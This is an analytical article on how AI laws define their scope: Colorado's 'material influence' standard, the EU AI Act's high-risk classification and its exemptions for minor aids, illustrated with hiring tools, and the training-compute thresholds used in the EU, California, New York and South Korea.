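Suppose an employer scores applicants by weighting the ranker 20 percent, a work test 40 percent and a recruiter's rating 40 percent, and interviews everyone who scores at least 70. One applicant gets 20 from the ranker and 80 on each of the others, so her total is 4 + 32 + 32 = 68. Without the ranker, she would have scored 80. Under Standard 1 the employer is covered, because a ranking that keeps someone from getting an interview is not trifling. Under Standard 2 the employer could argue that it isn't covered because the other criteria counted four times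 as much. But another factor under Standard 2 is whether the other information was consistent with the outcome, and here that information favored an interview, which weakens the employer's argument.

Standard 2 is more likely to fail when no one can separate a recruiter's judgment from the ranking. If she sees that an applicant ranks 350th and then finds the résumé unimpressive, her review looks independent even if the ranking influenced it. The legal blog Byte Back (2026) concluded that companies could more easily argue under Standard 2 that the law doesn't cover their tools.

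Both standards presume material influence when a tool ranks or scores a person, the decision-maker sees the result, and the outcome is consistent with it. The company can present evidence against the presumption. Crenshaw objected that this "conflates correlation with causation", and arithmetic supports the point. Suppose a tool ranks 400 applicants and a recruiter chooses 20 to interview without being influenced by the ranking. If the recruiter's choices overlap with the tool's top 20 only as much as chance would predict, one applicant is on both lists and 361 are on neither. The outcomes for those 362 applicants, about 90 percent of the total, are consistent with the ranking.

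Consistency is therefore poor evidence of influence, but the presumption is still useful because it makes the company produce the kind of evidence that researchers in New York lacked, such as a record showing that the recruiter formed her view before seeing the ranking.

In the interim draft of October 6, the attorney general chose Standard 2 and kept the presumption, according to Crenshaw. It is doubtful that "de minimis" can mean that, since the term usually refers to something trivial. Even CCIA (2026), a technology trade group that wanted a stricter test, described the statute's threshold as significantly lower than California's.

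At a hearing on October 26, business groups asked for more time to comply (Law360, *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*), while the privacy group EPIC and two consumer organizations urged stronger rules. The attorney general had said he would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, but Crenshaw noted that this statement does not bind him later. He must adopt rules on explanations and consumer rights by January 1, 2027, but a rule on "materially influence" is optional. His office does not appear to have published final rules by early December.

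Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could also delay the new law. Mills reported in October that the lawsuit was continuing and that enforcement remained suspended. But xAI sued over the 2024 text, and the act no longer includes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. To stop the new law, xAI would probably have to challenge the remaining notice and explanation requirements.

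## How does the EU AI Act separate high-risk systems from minor aids?

The EU's AI Act classifies systems before anyone sells them, whereas Colorado judges a tool by how much it influenced a decision, which may become clear only after people have used it. Most of the Act's duties for a high-risk AI system fall on its *provider*, the company that develops it and markets it under its own name. These duties include managing the system's risks, checking its training data and designing it so that people can oversee it. Whether they apply depends mainly on what the provider intends the system to do.

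The EU AI Act's high-risk category covers AI in products that safety law already regulates and AI for a list of sensitive uses. Article 6(3) exempts minor aids from the second group.

The most detailed guidance on both routes is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which appeared on May 19, more than three months after the Act's deadline. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, the Commission extended its consultation to July 23 and said it would adopt the final version by the end of the year. It had apparently not done so by early December. The guidelines will not bind courts, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national regulators to follow them.

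### Safety components of products

Article 6(1) covers AI in products such as lifts, toys, gas appliances and medical devices. The AI must be a *safety component* of the product or a regulated product itself, and EU product law must require an outside body to check the product before it goes on sale (a third-party conformity assessment).

A component qualifies as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce danger, as with a camera system that stops a robot when a worker comes too close, or if its failure could endanger people or property, whatever its purpose. The European Commission illustrates the second case with household heating. A program that tunes a gas burner to save fuel is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. A program that learns when a family is home and adjusts the heating is not a safety component if a fault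 would only make the house cold or the bill higher.

This test keeps most smart thermostats out of the high-risk category even if they meet the definition of an AI system. It also stops a manufacturer from escaping the rules by describing a dangerous component as a convenience. For example, an AI system that times a lift's doors may be designed to move people efficiently, but it can injure someone if it fails.

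The EU AI Act uses the requirement of an outside assessment as a proxy for danger, and this requirement covers more products than its wording suggests. Some product laws let manufacturers skip the outside body if they follow official technical standards. The Commission still counts these products as requiring an outside assessment, because otherwise manufacturers could choose their own risk class. A toy with an AI safety component can therefore be high-risk even if no outside body examines it.

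### The list of sensitive uses

Article 6(2) refers to Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. An AI system is not high-risk merely because it is used in one of these areas. In employment, for example, the list includes recruiting people, deciding on promotions and monitoring performance, but not allocating office space.

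San Francisco's face recognition ban used a general definition that did not distinguish unlocking an iPhone from identifying a stranger. Annex III separates the two by listing specific uses. It covers remote biometric identification but excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. A border gate that compares a traveler's face with her passport photo is therefore not high-risk on this ground, but the European Commission says it would be if it also compared her face with a criminal database.

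The same precision can leave gaps. Annex III covers systems that assess the creditworthiness of natural persons, not companies. Under the draft, this does not include assessing an owner who personally backs a loan to her company, because the company is the main beneficiary. If a bank refuses a bakery's loan because of the owner's own credit score, the scoring system may not be high-risk, although it would be if the provider also intended it for personal loans. The exclusion makes the rule underbroad if the aim is to protect people from unfair scoring.

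Annex III also leaves out AI that detects financial fraud, much as Colorado's new law does. The Commission must review the list every year and, under certain conditions, can add uses without a new law from Parliament and the Council. That makes underbreadth somewhat easier to correct than it was under the US autodialer law.

### Four conditions for an exemption

A list of high-risk uses also covers trivial tools. Recruitment, for example, includes programs that book interviews as well as programs that rank applicants. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no general exemption for such tools, and legislators added one in Article 6(3). Under it, a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it meets any of four conditions and does not profile people.

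An AI system can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it performs a **narrow procedural task**. A school can use AI to sort applications by the grade each child is applying for, since this doesn't assess whether the child should be admitted. A visa office's program may scan documents, file them in fixed folders and mark exact duplicates. It loses the exemption if it hides documents, ranks them by value or labels them "useful" and "less useful", because it then influences what the official sees.

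**Improving finished human work.** A program may polish the language of a decision that an official has already written. The Commission stresses that the law uses the word "improve", not "review", so the program must not produce a materially different result. Error checking is harder to classify because two passages in the Commission's draft guidelines are hard to reconcile. One allows programs that flag mistakes in finished work, while the other states that an improvement should not change anyone's rights or economic position. If a program detects that an official added up a family's income incorrectly, the correction could change the family's benefits. The program probably still counts as a minor aid if it only flags the mistake and the official decides what to do.

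One condition covers AI that detects patterns in past decisions, such as a program a school uses to find inconsistencies in a teacher's grading. It allows AI a larger role than the other conditions do, because the comparison may lead someone to change a decision. But a person must have finished the original assessment, the program may only compare it with earlier ones, and any change requires proper human review. The program may not work out criteria from past grades and use them to propose a new grade.

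A program performs a preparatory task if it finds the legal provisions and internal guidelines that an official needs to decide a claim for public benefits, without evaluating the claim. If it recommends approving or refusing the claim, its task is no longer preparatory.

The European Commission reads all four conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also says no separate risk assessment is necessary. A system that meets a condition may be exempt even if some risk remains, while a harmless system that meets none is still classified as high-risk. The conditions are therefore proxies too, chosen because systems that meet them usually do not affect the substance of a decision.

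An exempt system can still pose a risk. In one of the Commission's own examples, the draft exempts a program that extracts information from résumés and puts it in a database for recruiters to search. If the program misses an applicant's nursing license, she will not appear when a recruiter searches for licensed nurses. The mistake can exclude her as completely as a low ranking would, and the recruiter is less likely to notice it. The draft is also unclear about why the program is exempt, because it calls the work a narrow procedural task but cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks.

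### Profiling cancels the exemption

A system that profiles people is always high-risk if its use is on the list, even if it meets one of the four conditions. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. Using people's age or height to predict how well they will do a job is profiling, but simply sorting them by age or height may not be.

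Under this rule, the tools that caused most of the difficulty in New York and Colorado do not count as minor aids. A résumé ranker evaluates applicants, so its provider cannot claim that it merely prepares the recruiter's decision. The draft's hiring examples show which tools the Commission would treat as high-risk and which it would not.

| Hiring tool | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Advises an applicant on improving her own résumé | Not a listed use | The applicant controls it, outside the employer's selection process |
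| Flags discriminatory wording in job ads | Not a listed use | It does not recruit or select anyone |
| Schedules interviews | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Checks a lawyer's bar membership in an official register | Exempt | It only confirms a fact |
| Writes a job description from the recruiter's list of requirements | Exempt | The recruiter has already chosen the requirements |
| Chooses the requirements and writes the description | High-risk | The requirements influence who can get the job |
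| Searches online profiles and produces a shortlist | High-risk | It filters candidates |
| Ranks applicants for a recruiter | High-risk | It evaluates candidates |

The two programs that write job descriptions may use the same language model, but in one case a person sets the job's requirements and in the other the program does. If a program that sets requirements learned from past hiring, it might list qualifications that exclude people the employer rarely hired before. A distinction based on who sets the requirements therefore matches the risk better than one based on the technology would.

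The table does not list a chatbot that summarizes applications. Colorado's new law excludes such a chatbot if it does nothing else. The Commission would exempt a program that only converts file formats or puts degrees into standard categories, but not one that writes "competence profiles" that affect who makes the shortlist. A chatbot that summarizes applications could be exempt or not, depending on whether its summaries select and weigh an applicant's strengths.

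The profiling rule can also cover tools that help prevent discrimination. The draft exempts a program that looks for bias in past hiring decisions if the data are anonymous. But the program is high-risk if it evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who made those decisions. This would seem overbroad if the law aimed only to protect applicants, but Annex III also protects workers, including recruiters, from unfair monitoring.

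### Adding a human reviewer

In the European Commission's view, human involvement does not change a system's intended purpose under the AI Act, so a tool that ranks job applicants remains high-risk even if a recruiter makes every decision. A reviewer's role can help show that the system's task is narrow or preparatory, but a provider cannot exempt a system just by requiring a person to take part. California's rules, by contrast, leave out a ranking tool if a qualified employee reviews its output and can overrule it.

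This removes much of the uncertainty about how heavily a recruiter relies on a score, since a vendor does not need to know whether its customers give the ranking a weight of 20 or 40 percent. It also makes the Act somewhat overbroad, because the vendor has the same duties even when customers barely look at the ranking.

Vendors could also try to avoid the rules by dividing a system into parts. One program might extract facts from résumés, another compare those facts with the job description, and a third arrange interviews with the best matches. The first and third might each qualify for the exemption if sold alone. Under the draft, regulators should assess the programs together if their combined output materially influences decisions about individuals. The law firm Freshfields notes that the same principle applies to AI agents that work together.

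The draft excludes parts from a high-risk system if they are genuinely separable and do not contribute to its high-risk purpose. In Weitzel's example, a hiring app consults a weather app. The weather app is an independent product and does not select candidates, so it would probably stay outside the high-risk system.

### General office assistants

Intended purpose is harder to determine for an AI assistant that writes emails, summarizes meetings and answers questions about documents. A manager can paste ten résumés into it and ask for the best three, and a capable assistant can do this even if its provider never designed it for hiring.

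If a provider's materials describe such a system as broadly useful and "do not consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses", the European Commission treats those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, which makes it high-risk. This applies especially when the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable, as they do for most modern assistants.

A provider cannot rely on terms of service that exclude high-risk uses if its other materials encourage them. For example, a ban on hiring decisions would not be enough if the provider also showed a video of the assistant picking the best applicant. The limits must be clear and consistent across the instructions, contracts, advertisements and technical documents. A provider would probably have to address every area in Annex III that its assistant could plausibly serve, including exam grading, credit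 scoring and asylum applications.

If the final guidelines keep this reading, an assistant marketed broadly, with no excluded uses, could be high-risk even though nearly everyone uses it for letters and meeting notes. The four conditions would not exempt it, because ranking applicants involves profiling. Another provider could sell an equally capable assistant with consistent exclusions and have none of the high-risk duties. The distinction is easy to apply and gives providers a reason to discourage risky uses, but it depends little on what either assistant can do.

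The Commission's reading also fits awkwardly with the Act. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, "as specified" in its materials. The Act separately defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as a use outside that purpose. A brochure that promises help with "everyday office work" does not specify hiring, so the Commission is treating a use the provider never mentioned as an intended one. It has a practical reason to do so. Otherwise, a provider could avoid the rules by never mentioning hiring, while profiting from customers who use its assistant to rank applicants.

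Exclusions move some of the responsibility to customers. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk can take on the duties of a provider. An employer that uses an AI office assistant to rank applicants despite the exclusion may have to document and test a system it did not build. Few small employers could do this, so for them the rule would almost amount to a ban on that use. It is less clear whether a single request from one manager changes the system's intended purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

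### What changed in July 2026

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Legislators accepted that the old definition of a safety component was unclear and could classify too many systems as high-risk. Under the new definition, a component has a safety function only if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. According to the regulation's introduction, this excludes systems meant solely for convenience, user assistance or better performance.

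The amendment mainly gives manufacturers a firmer basis for excluding systems whose failure would be harmless. It otherwise changes little, because the draft guidelines had already described a safety function in nearly the same words two months earlier, and the new definition keeps the second way to qualify. The program that tunes a gas burner is therefore still a safety component if its failure could cause a fire.

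The Omnibus also moved machinery to another part of the Act, where only a few of its articles apply directly. Legislators wanted to avoid overlap with the EU's Machinery Regulation and reduce duplicate paperwork, not to exempt dangerous machines. The camera system that stops a robot can still be high-risk under Article 6(1), but most of its requirements will come from machinery law. The Commission must add rules to that law that give a consistent level of protection and apply by August 2, 2028, so the result will depend on what it writes.

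The duties now begin on December 2, 2027, for the uses in Annex III and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. These dates are 16 and 12 months later than originally planned, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the first standard for high-risk systems had appeared that month and that the rest were still in development.

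### How many systems are high-risk?

The Commission estimated in 2021 that 5 to 15 percent of AI applications would be high-risk. In a later survey of European AI startups, about a third expected their systems to be high-risk. The startups may have misunderstood the proposal or had a reason to exaggerate its burden, but the gap worried investors and technology companies.

A better test is to classify actual systems one at a time. In *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), appliedAI, a Munich initiative that helps companies adopt AI, did this for 106 systems used in business functions such as human resources, finance and production. It classified 18 percent as high-risk and 42 percent as low-risk, and could not clearly classify the other 40 percent. Many of the unclear ones concerned employment, critical infrastructure, law enforcement or product safety.

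The high-risk share in this sample could therefore range from 18 to 58 percent. Treating every doubtful case as high-risk rather than low-risk would more than triple the number of systems that carry the duties. appliedAI argued that this uncertainty slows investment, because a company may drop a useful project when it cannot tell what complying will cost.

The study does not show how common high-risk systems are across the EU, because it counted types of business software, not the people each one affects, and did not draw a random sample of all AI in use. It is also more than three years old, and appliedAI worked with drafts of the Act from before legislators had agreed on the four conditions in Article 6(3). The share of unclear cases is probably lower today, since the 2026 guidelines would resolve many of the questions about hiring and the new definition of a safety component should resolve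 some about products.

### Providers classify themselves

In September 2023, more than 100 civil society groups urged legislators to remove the planned exemption because it would let developers decide whether their own systems were high-risk. A company that saves money by choosing the lower category has a reason to choose it when the classification is unclear.

Legislators kept the exemption but limited it to the four conditions and added the rule on profiling. A provider that claims the exemption must record its reasoning before the system goes on sale. According to the European Commission, the record should describe the system's purpose, explain which condition applies and show why the system does not profile people. National authorities can ask for the record, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

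The provider must also enter the exempted system in an EU database. The Commission proposed abolishing this duty in November 2025, but the final Omnibus kept the duty and only reduced the information required. The European Union called registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". An EU regulator could search the database for exempted recruitment tools and start with those that sound most like tools that rank candidates. New York has no such record of employers that consider themselves outside its hiring law.

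A provider has to register a system only if it accepts that the system has a use listed in Annex III. If it decides the system has no listed use, it does not have to register it or write down why. The maker of a general office assistant that consistently rules out its use in hiring would be in that position, even if some employers use the assistant to choose whom to interview.

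## Do training-compute thresholds pick out the models that pose the most risk?

A list of sensitive uses works poorly for an AI model that can write letters, find security flaws in software and plan a chemistry experiment. For the most capable of these models, lawmakers in the EU, California, New York and South Korea have instead based the trigger on how much computation went into training. Like the processing speeds in the export limits of the 1990s, this amount is a proxy that technical progress can make outdated. A fixed threshold can become overbroad because more models pass it every year, and at the same time underbroad because developers keep learning to reach the same level of ability with less computation.

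### How developers count training compute

Developers train a language model on text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The computer repeatedly predicts the next token and then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the prediction better. Regulators count this work in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. The usual estimate is:

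training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the computer works out the correction. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

6 × 10¹¹ × (1.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is just above the AI Act's threshold. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those the formula counts only the parameters in use.

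Training compute can also be calculated from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculated that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that rate, 10²⁵ operations would take about 1,000 chips running for a year. They estimated that the computation would cost about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶, assuming a low rental price and leaving out staff and experiments. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gave a higher estimate of tens of millions of euros for 10²⁵.

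Regulators like to use training compute largely because they can know it early. A developer plans a large training run months ahead and knows roughly how much computation it will take, but nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. Training compute is also easy to calculate, and a company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without seeing the model. Heim and Koessler added that a developer cannot easily cut the computation without making the model worse, and that the cost of large runs keeps most small companies and universities below the threshold.

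Training compute is indirectly related to risk. Models trained with more compute tend to have lower prediction error, models with lower error tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk. Heim and Koessler called training compute "a very crude proxy for risk" because none of these three correlations is perfect.

The laws also need to specify which computation counts. The AI Act's recitals count fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, and the production of artificial training data. A model with 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of initial training is below the EU threshold, but fine-tuning that adds 10 percent takes it over, to 1.045 × 10²⁵. Heim and Koessler would have counted only the initial run, because fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent and, apart from one small robotics model, never more than about 14 percent. Developers have since put much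 more computation into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving tasks, so counting only the initial run would now leave out more.

### The thresholds and their duties

The United States set the first of these thresholds in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report any plans to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to report how they protected the model from theft and what testers found when they tried to make it do harm. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

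The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is a tenth of the order's general threshold. The Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model above 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses *systemic risk*, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the EU as a whole. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

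The EU threshold has some flexibility. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that a provider above it can argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that this argument must rest on the model's capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, taking into account factors such as the number of users. It can also change the threshold without a new law from Parliament and the Council. The consolidated text of July 2026, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, still sets it at 10²⁵.

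California's first attempt, SB 1047, was aimed at models that took at least $100 million of computing power to train, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 but signed SB 53 a year later. The enacted text (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

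SB 53 requires every developer of a frontier model to publish basic facts about it and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. According to the California State Assembly, legislators raised the revenue cutoff from $100 million and removed models below the compute threshold from the bill's scope to meet opponents' concerns.

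New York's original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act used a different test, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. It covered developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computation for such models. It also covered some smaller models that developers had trained on a larger model's output to give them similar abilities, a method called distillation, if the computation cost more than $5 million.

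Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The new text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's definitions and has no clause on distilled models. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

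According to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), South Korea's AI safety duties apply only to systems that took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train, use cutting-edge technology and are likely to affect fundamental rights widely and significantly. The duties could stop applying to a model once its technology is no longer cutting-edge, even though its training compute has not changed. But deciding what counts as "cutting-edge" takes judgment, so a developer can't tell from compute alone whether a model that meets the threshold is covered.

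| Law | Compute threshold | Other conditions | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological data | None | Report plans, security and test results | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Provider can rebut; Commission can designate smaller models | Notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Full duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish a risk plan and test summaries, report incidents | In force |
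| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Same revenue test | Similar, with faster incident reports | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ | Cutting-edge technology and broad impact on rights | Submit results of risk assessment and reduction | In force; fines generally deferred for at least a year from January 2026 |

### Four models under the rules

The formula makes it possible to test these thresholds on four invented models:

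- **Model A:** a general model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, from a company with $2 billion in revenue.
- **Model B:** a general model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, from a startup with $3 billion from investors but only $50 million in revenue.
- **Model C:** a biology model with 10 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of genetic data.
- **Model D:** a general model with 30 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, which works on each question for a long time and matches Model B on tests.

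| Model | Training compute | EU AI Act | Executive Order 14110 | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.02 × 10²⁵ | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| B | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Covered | Covered | Lighter duties only |
| C | 1.2 × 10²³ | Probably not, because it is not general-purpose | Covered | Not covered |
| D | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | Only if the Commission designates it | Not covered | Not covered |

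Model A may be the least worrying of the four, since many newer models can do more, yet its provider has all the EU's duties unless it rebuts the presumption. Model D can do what Model B can but meets none of the automatic triggers. Model B shows the weakness of the revenue test. Its developer can afford the same risk management as a larger company but doesn't owe California a plan for catastrophic risk, because it has few customers. New York's original test would probably have treated it as a large developer once it had spent more than $100 million on computation.

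Only the order that is no longer in force covered Model C. The California and New York laws would not cover it even if its developer had used a thousand times as much computation, because they apply only to models with broad training data and general abilities.

### More models pass every year

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models would exceed the fixed thresholds by the end of 2028. They projected that the total computation used for AI would grow about fourfold a year and assumed that companies would use 30 to 40 percent of it to train models they release. They divided that training computation among large and small models in the proportions they found for 2017 to 2023.

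| Threshold | Median forecast | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵, total by the end of 2028 | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10²⁶, total by the end of 2028 | 81 models | 45 to 148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far | 14 to 16 models a year | 6 to 35 a year |

In April 2025, when the forecasts were written, the research group Epoch AI estimated that about 30 publicly available models had passed 10²⁵ floating-point operations and two had passed 10²⁶. Under the median forecasts, in less than four years there would be more than five times as many models above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ and about 40 times as many above 10²⁶.

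These figures are not forecasts of how many models each law will cover, because some developers will not offer their models in the EU, and some large models produce only images or video and may not count as general-purpose. Kumar and Manning's data came from a list of notable models, which probably leaves out many well below the frontier. The upper end of the interval for the 10²⁵ threshold may therefore be closer to the truth than the median.

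Developers can easily measure the compute they use to train a model, but they often do not publish it. Outsiders often have to infer it, so counts of the models above a threshold are uncertain. The Asia Business Daily reported in September 2025 that no model in the world met South Korea's standard of 10²⁶ operations, five months after Epoch AI had estimated that two did.

Whether a growing count shows overbreadth depends on the law's aim. If all 165 models could help someone build a weapon, a law against that risk should cover all of them. But the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, and California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Given those aims, the laws should stop covering a model that was among the best in 2024 but is ordinary in 2028. A fixed threshold would still cover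 that model and others of equal capability.

Kumar and Manning propose tying the threshold to the largest training run so far, which keeps the number of covered models fairly stable. For example, if the threshold is a tenth of the largest run and that run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the law covers models above 5 × 10²⁵. When someone trains a model with 2 × 10²⁷, the threshold rises to 2 × 10²⁶, and a model at 10²⁶ is no longer covered. This suits a regulator who wants to watch the frontier and has staff for about 15 models a year. It is much less useful to a regulator worried about weapons, because the model at 10²⁶ is still as capable as it was before the threshold rose. The US Defense Department faced the same problem when it rejected an automatic formula for computer exports. Developers would also need to know the size of their competitors' largest runs, which companies tend to keep secret.

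The laws now in force leave revising the thresholds to officials or legislators. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them. It must consider whether developers could tell before training if the law would cover them and whether outsiders could check, two criteria that favor a fixed number.

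### Capable models below the threshold

Newsom's veto message on SB 1047 criticized the bill as both too narrow and too broad. He warned that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a risky setting.

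SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed, has a compute threshold similar to SB 1047's. The bills differ more in the duties they impose. SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety measures before they began training, while SB 53 mostly requires them to publish and report what they do. This reduces the burden on developers whose low-risk models exceed the threshold, but it doesn't address risky models that fall below it. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose "significant catastrophic risk" in the future and may then need another law.

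A dangerous model may fall below the threshold as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the computation needed for a particular ability halves every year. An ability that takes 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in two years, and after that new models could have it while staying below the EU's threshold. Laws that rely on such thresholds would cover the older model but not a newer one with the same ability.

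The price of using AI has fallen even faster. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This estimate covers the cost of running models and also reflects cheaper hardware, so regulators can't use it to decide how quickly to lower a training threshold. But it suggests that an ability found only in the most expensive systems when a law passes may be cheap and widespread by the time the law takes effect.

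A second reason is that a model can do more if it uses more computation when answering, either by working through a problem at length or by producing many answers and choosing among them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and British plans for frontier AI, and found that none imposed a duty based on computation at the time of use. A law could try to count this computation, but the total would depend on what customers asked the model to do. The same model might use very little on a recipe and a great deal on a search for software flaws.

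Specialized models are the third gap. The revoked order set a lower threshold for biology to close it, but Heim and Koessler were unsure that this made sense. AI tools for biology generally take about a hundredth of the computation that general models take to train, so a threshold low enough to include them would cover many laboratories. The tools' abilities also depend more on data quality, and researchers have little evidence on how they improve with scale. A biology threshold could therefore burden many harmless projects and still miss a dangerous one with unusually good data.

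### The dispute over a first filter

Sara Hooker, who then headed a research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the most detailed case against these thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between computation and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support a fixed number. She pointed out that no policy had justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, and that problems such as toxic text and leaked personal data appear in far smaller models. She concluded that compute thresholds as then designed were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

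Hooker's main evidence was that small models often outperform much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon, with 180 billion. But training computation also depends on the amount of data. Falcon was trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on about 15 trillion, so Falcon took roughly 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Llama 3 roughly 7.2 × 10²³. Llama 3 therefore had less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters but used about a fifth of the computation. The comparison still supports Hooker, since the model trained with less computation did better, but less strongly than the parameter counts suggest.

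Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had raised relevant problems but misjudged what the thresholds are for. They argued that regulators and companies should use a compute threshold only as an initial filter to choose which models to examine. Closer tests would then determine which safeguards a model needs, and a developer could drop early precautions that proved unnecessary. They compared this to US environmental assessments, in which a site is studied closely only if the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level. They also thought most AI rules should not depend on compute at all. Bias in hiring, for example, depends on how an employer uses a tool.

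This answers the charge of overbreadth well, because covering 50 harmless models imposes little burden if crossing the threshold leads only to a notice and some tests. The AI Act partly follows this approach by letting providers rebut the presumption, although a provider must meet the full duties until it succeeds.

The reply is weaker on underbreadth, because a second round of tests can clear a harmless model that the filter caught but cannot find a dangerous one that the filter missed. Model D would never be tested. The Commission's power to designate smaller models helps only if someone notices them, and California and New York have no equivalent power. A single threshold also cannot be lowered and raised at once, and Heim and Koessler saw reasons for both. They acknowledged that more efficient training weakens the threshold and is a reason to lower it over time. Their reasons to raise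 it included evidence that covered models are harmless and cheaper chips that bring small companies within the rules.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* conceded that smaller models sometimes beat larger ones, but argued that the most advanced models had consistently used the most training compute, so new dangers would probably appear there first. Hooker's examples are compatible with this, since most of them are newer small models overtaking older large ones. A compute threshold is therefore reasonably good at finding the first model with a dangerous ability, but poor at finding later models that need less compute to reach it. The first model is the one that matters for a duty to warn the government about new abilities, but the later ones may matter more for a duty to prevent misuse, because more people can get them.

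Hooker proposed a threshold that adjusts automatically, set at a percentile of the models released each year, and an index that combines compute with several other measures. If developers release 300 models in a year and the law covers the top 5 percent, it covers 15. This solves the problem of a growing number of covered models, but the law would cover 15 whether none of the 300 were dangerous or 40 were.

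### Regulating the developer instead

In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, the policy writer Dean Ball described the basic aim of the American executive order as getting four companies to talk to the government about their safety plans. He thought a compute threshold was good enough for that, but not for rules that impose real costs.

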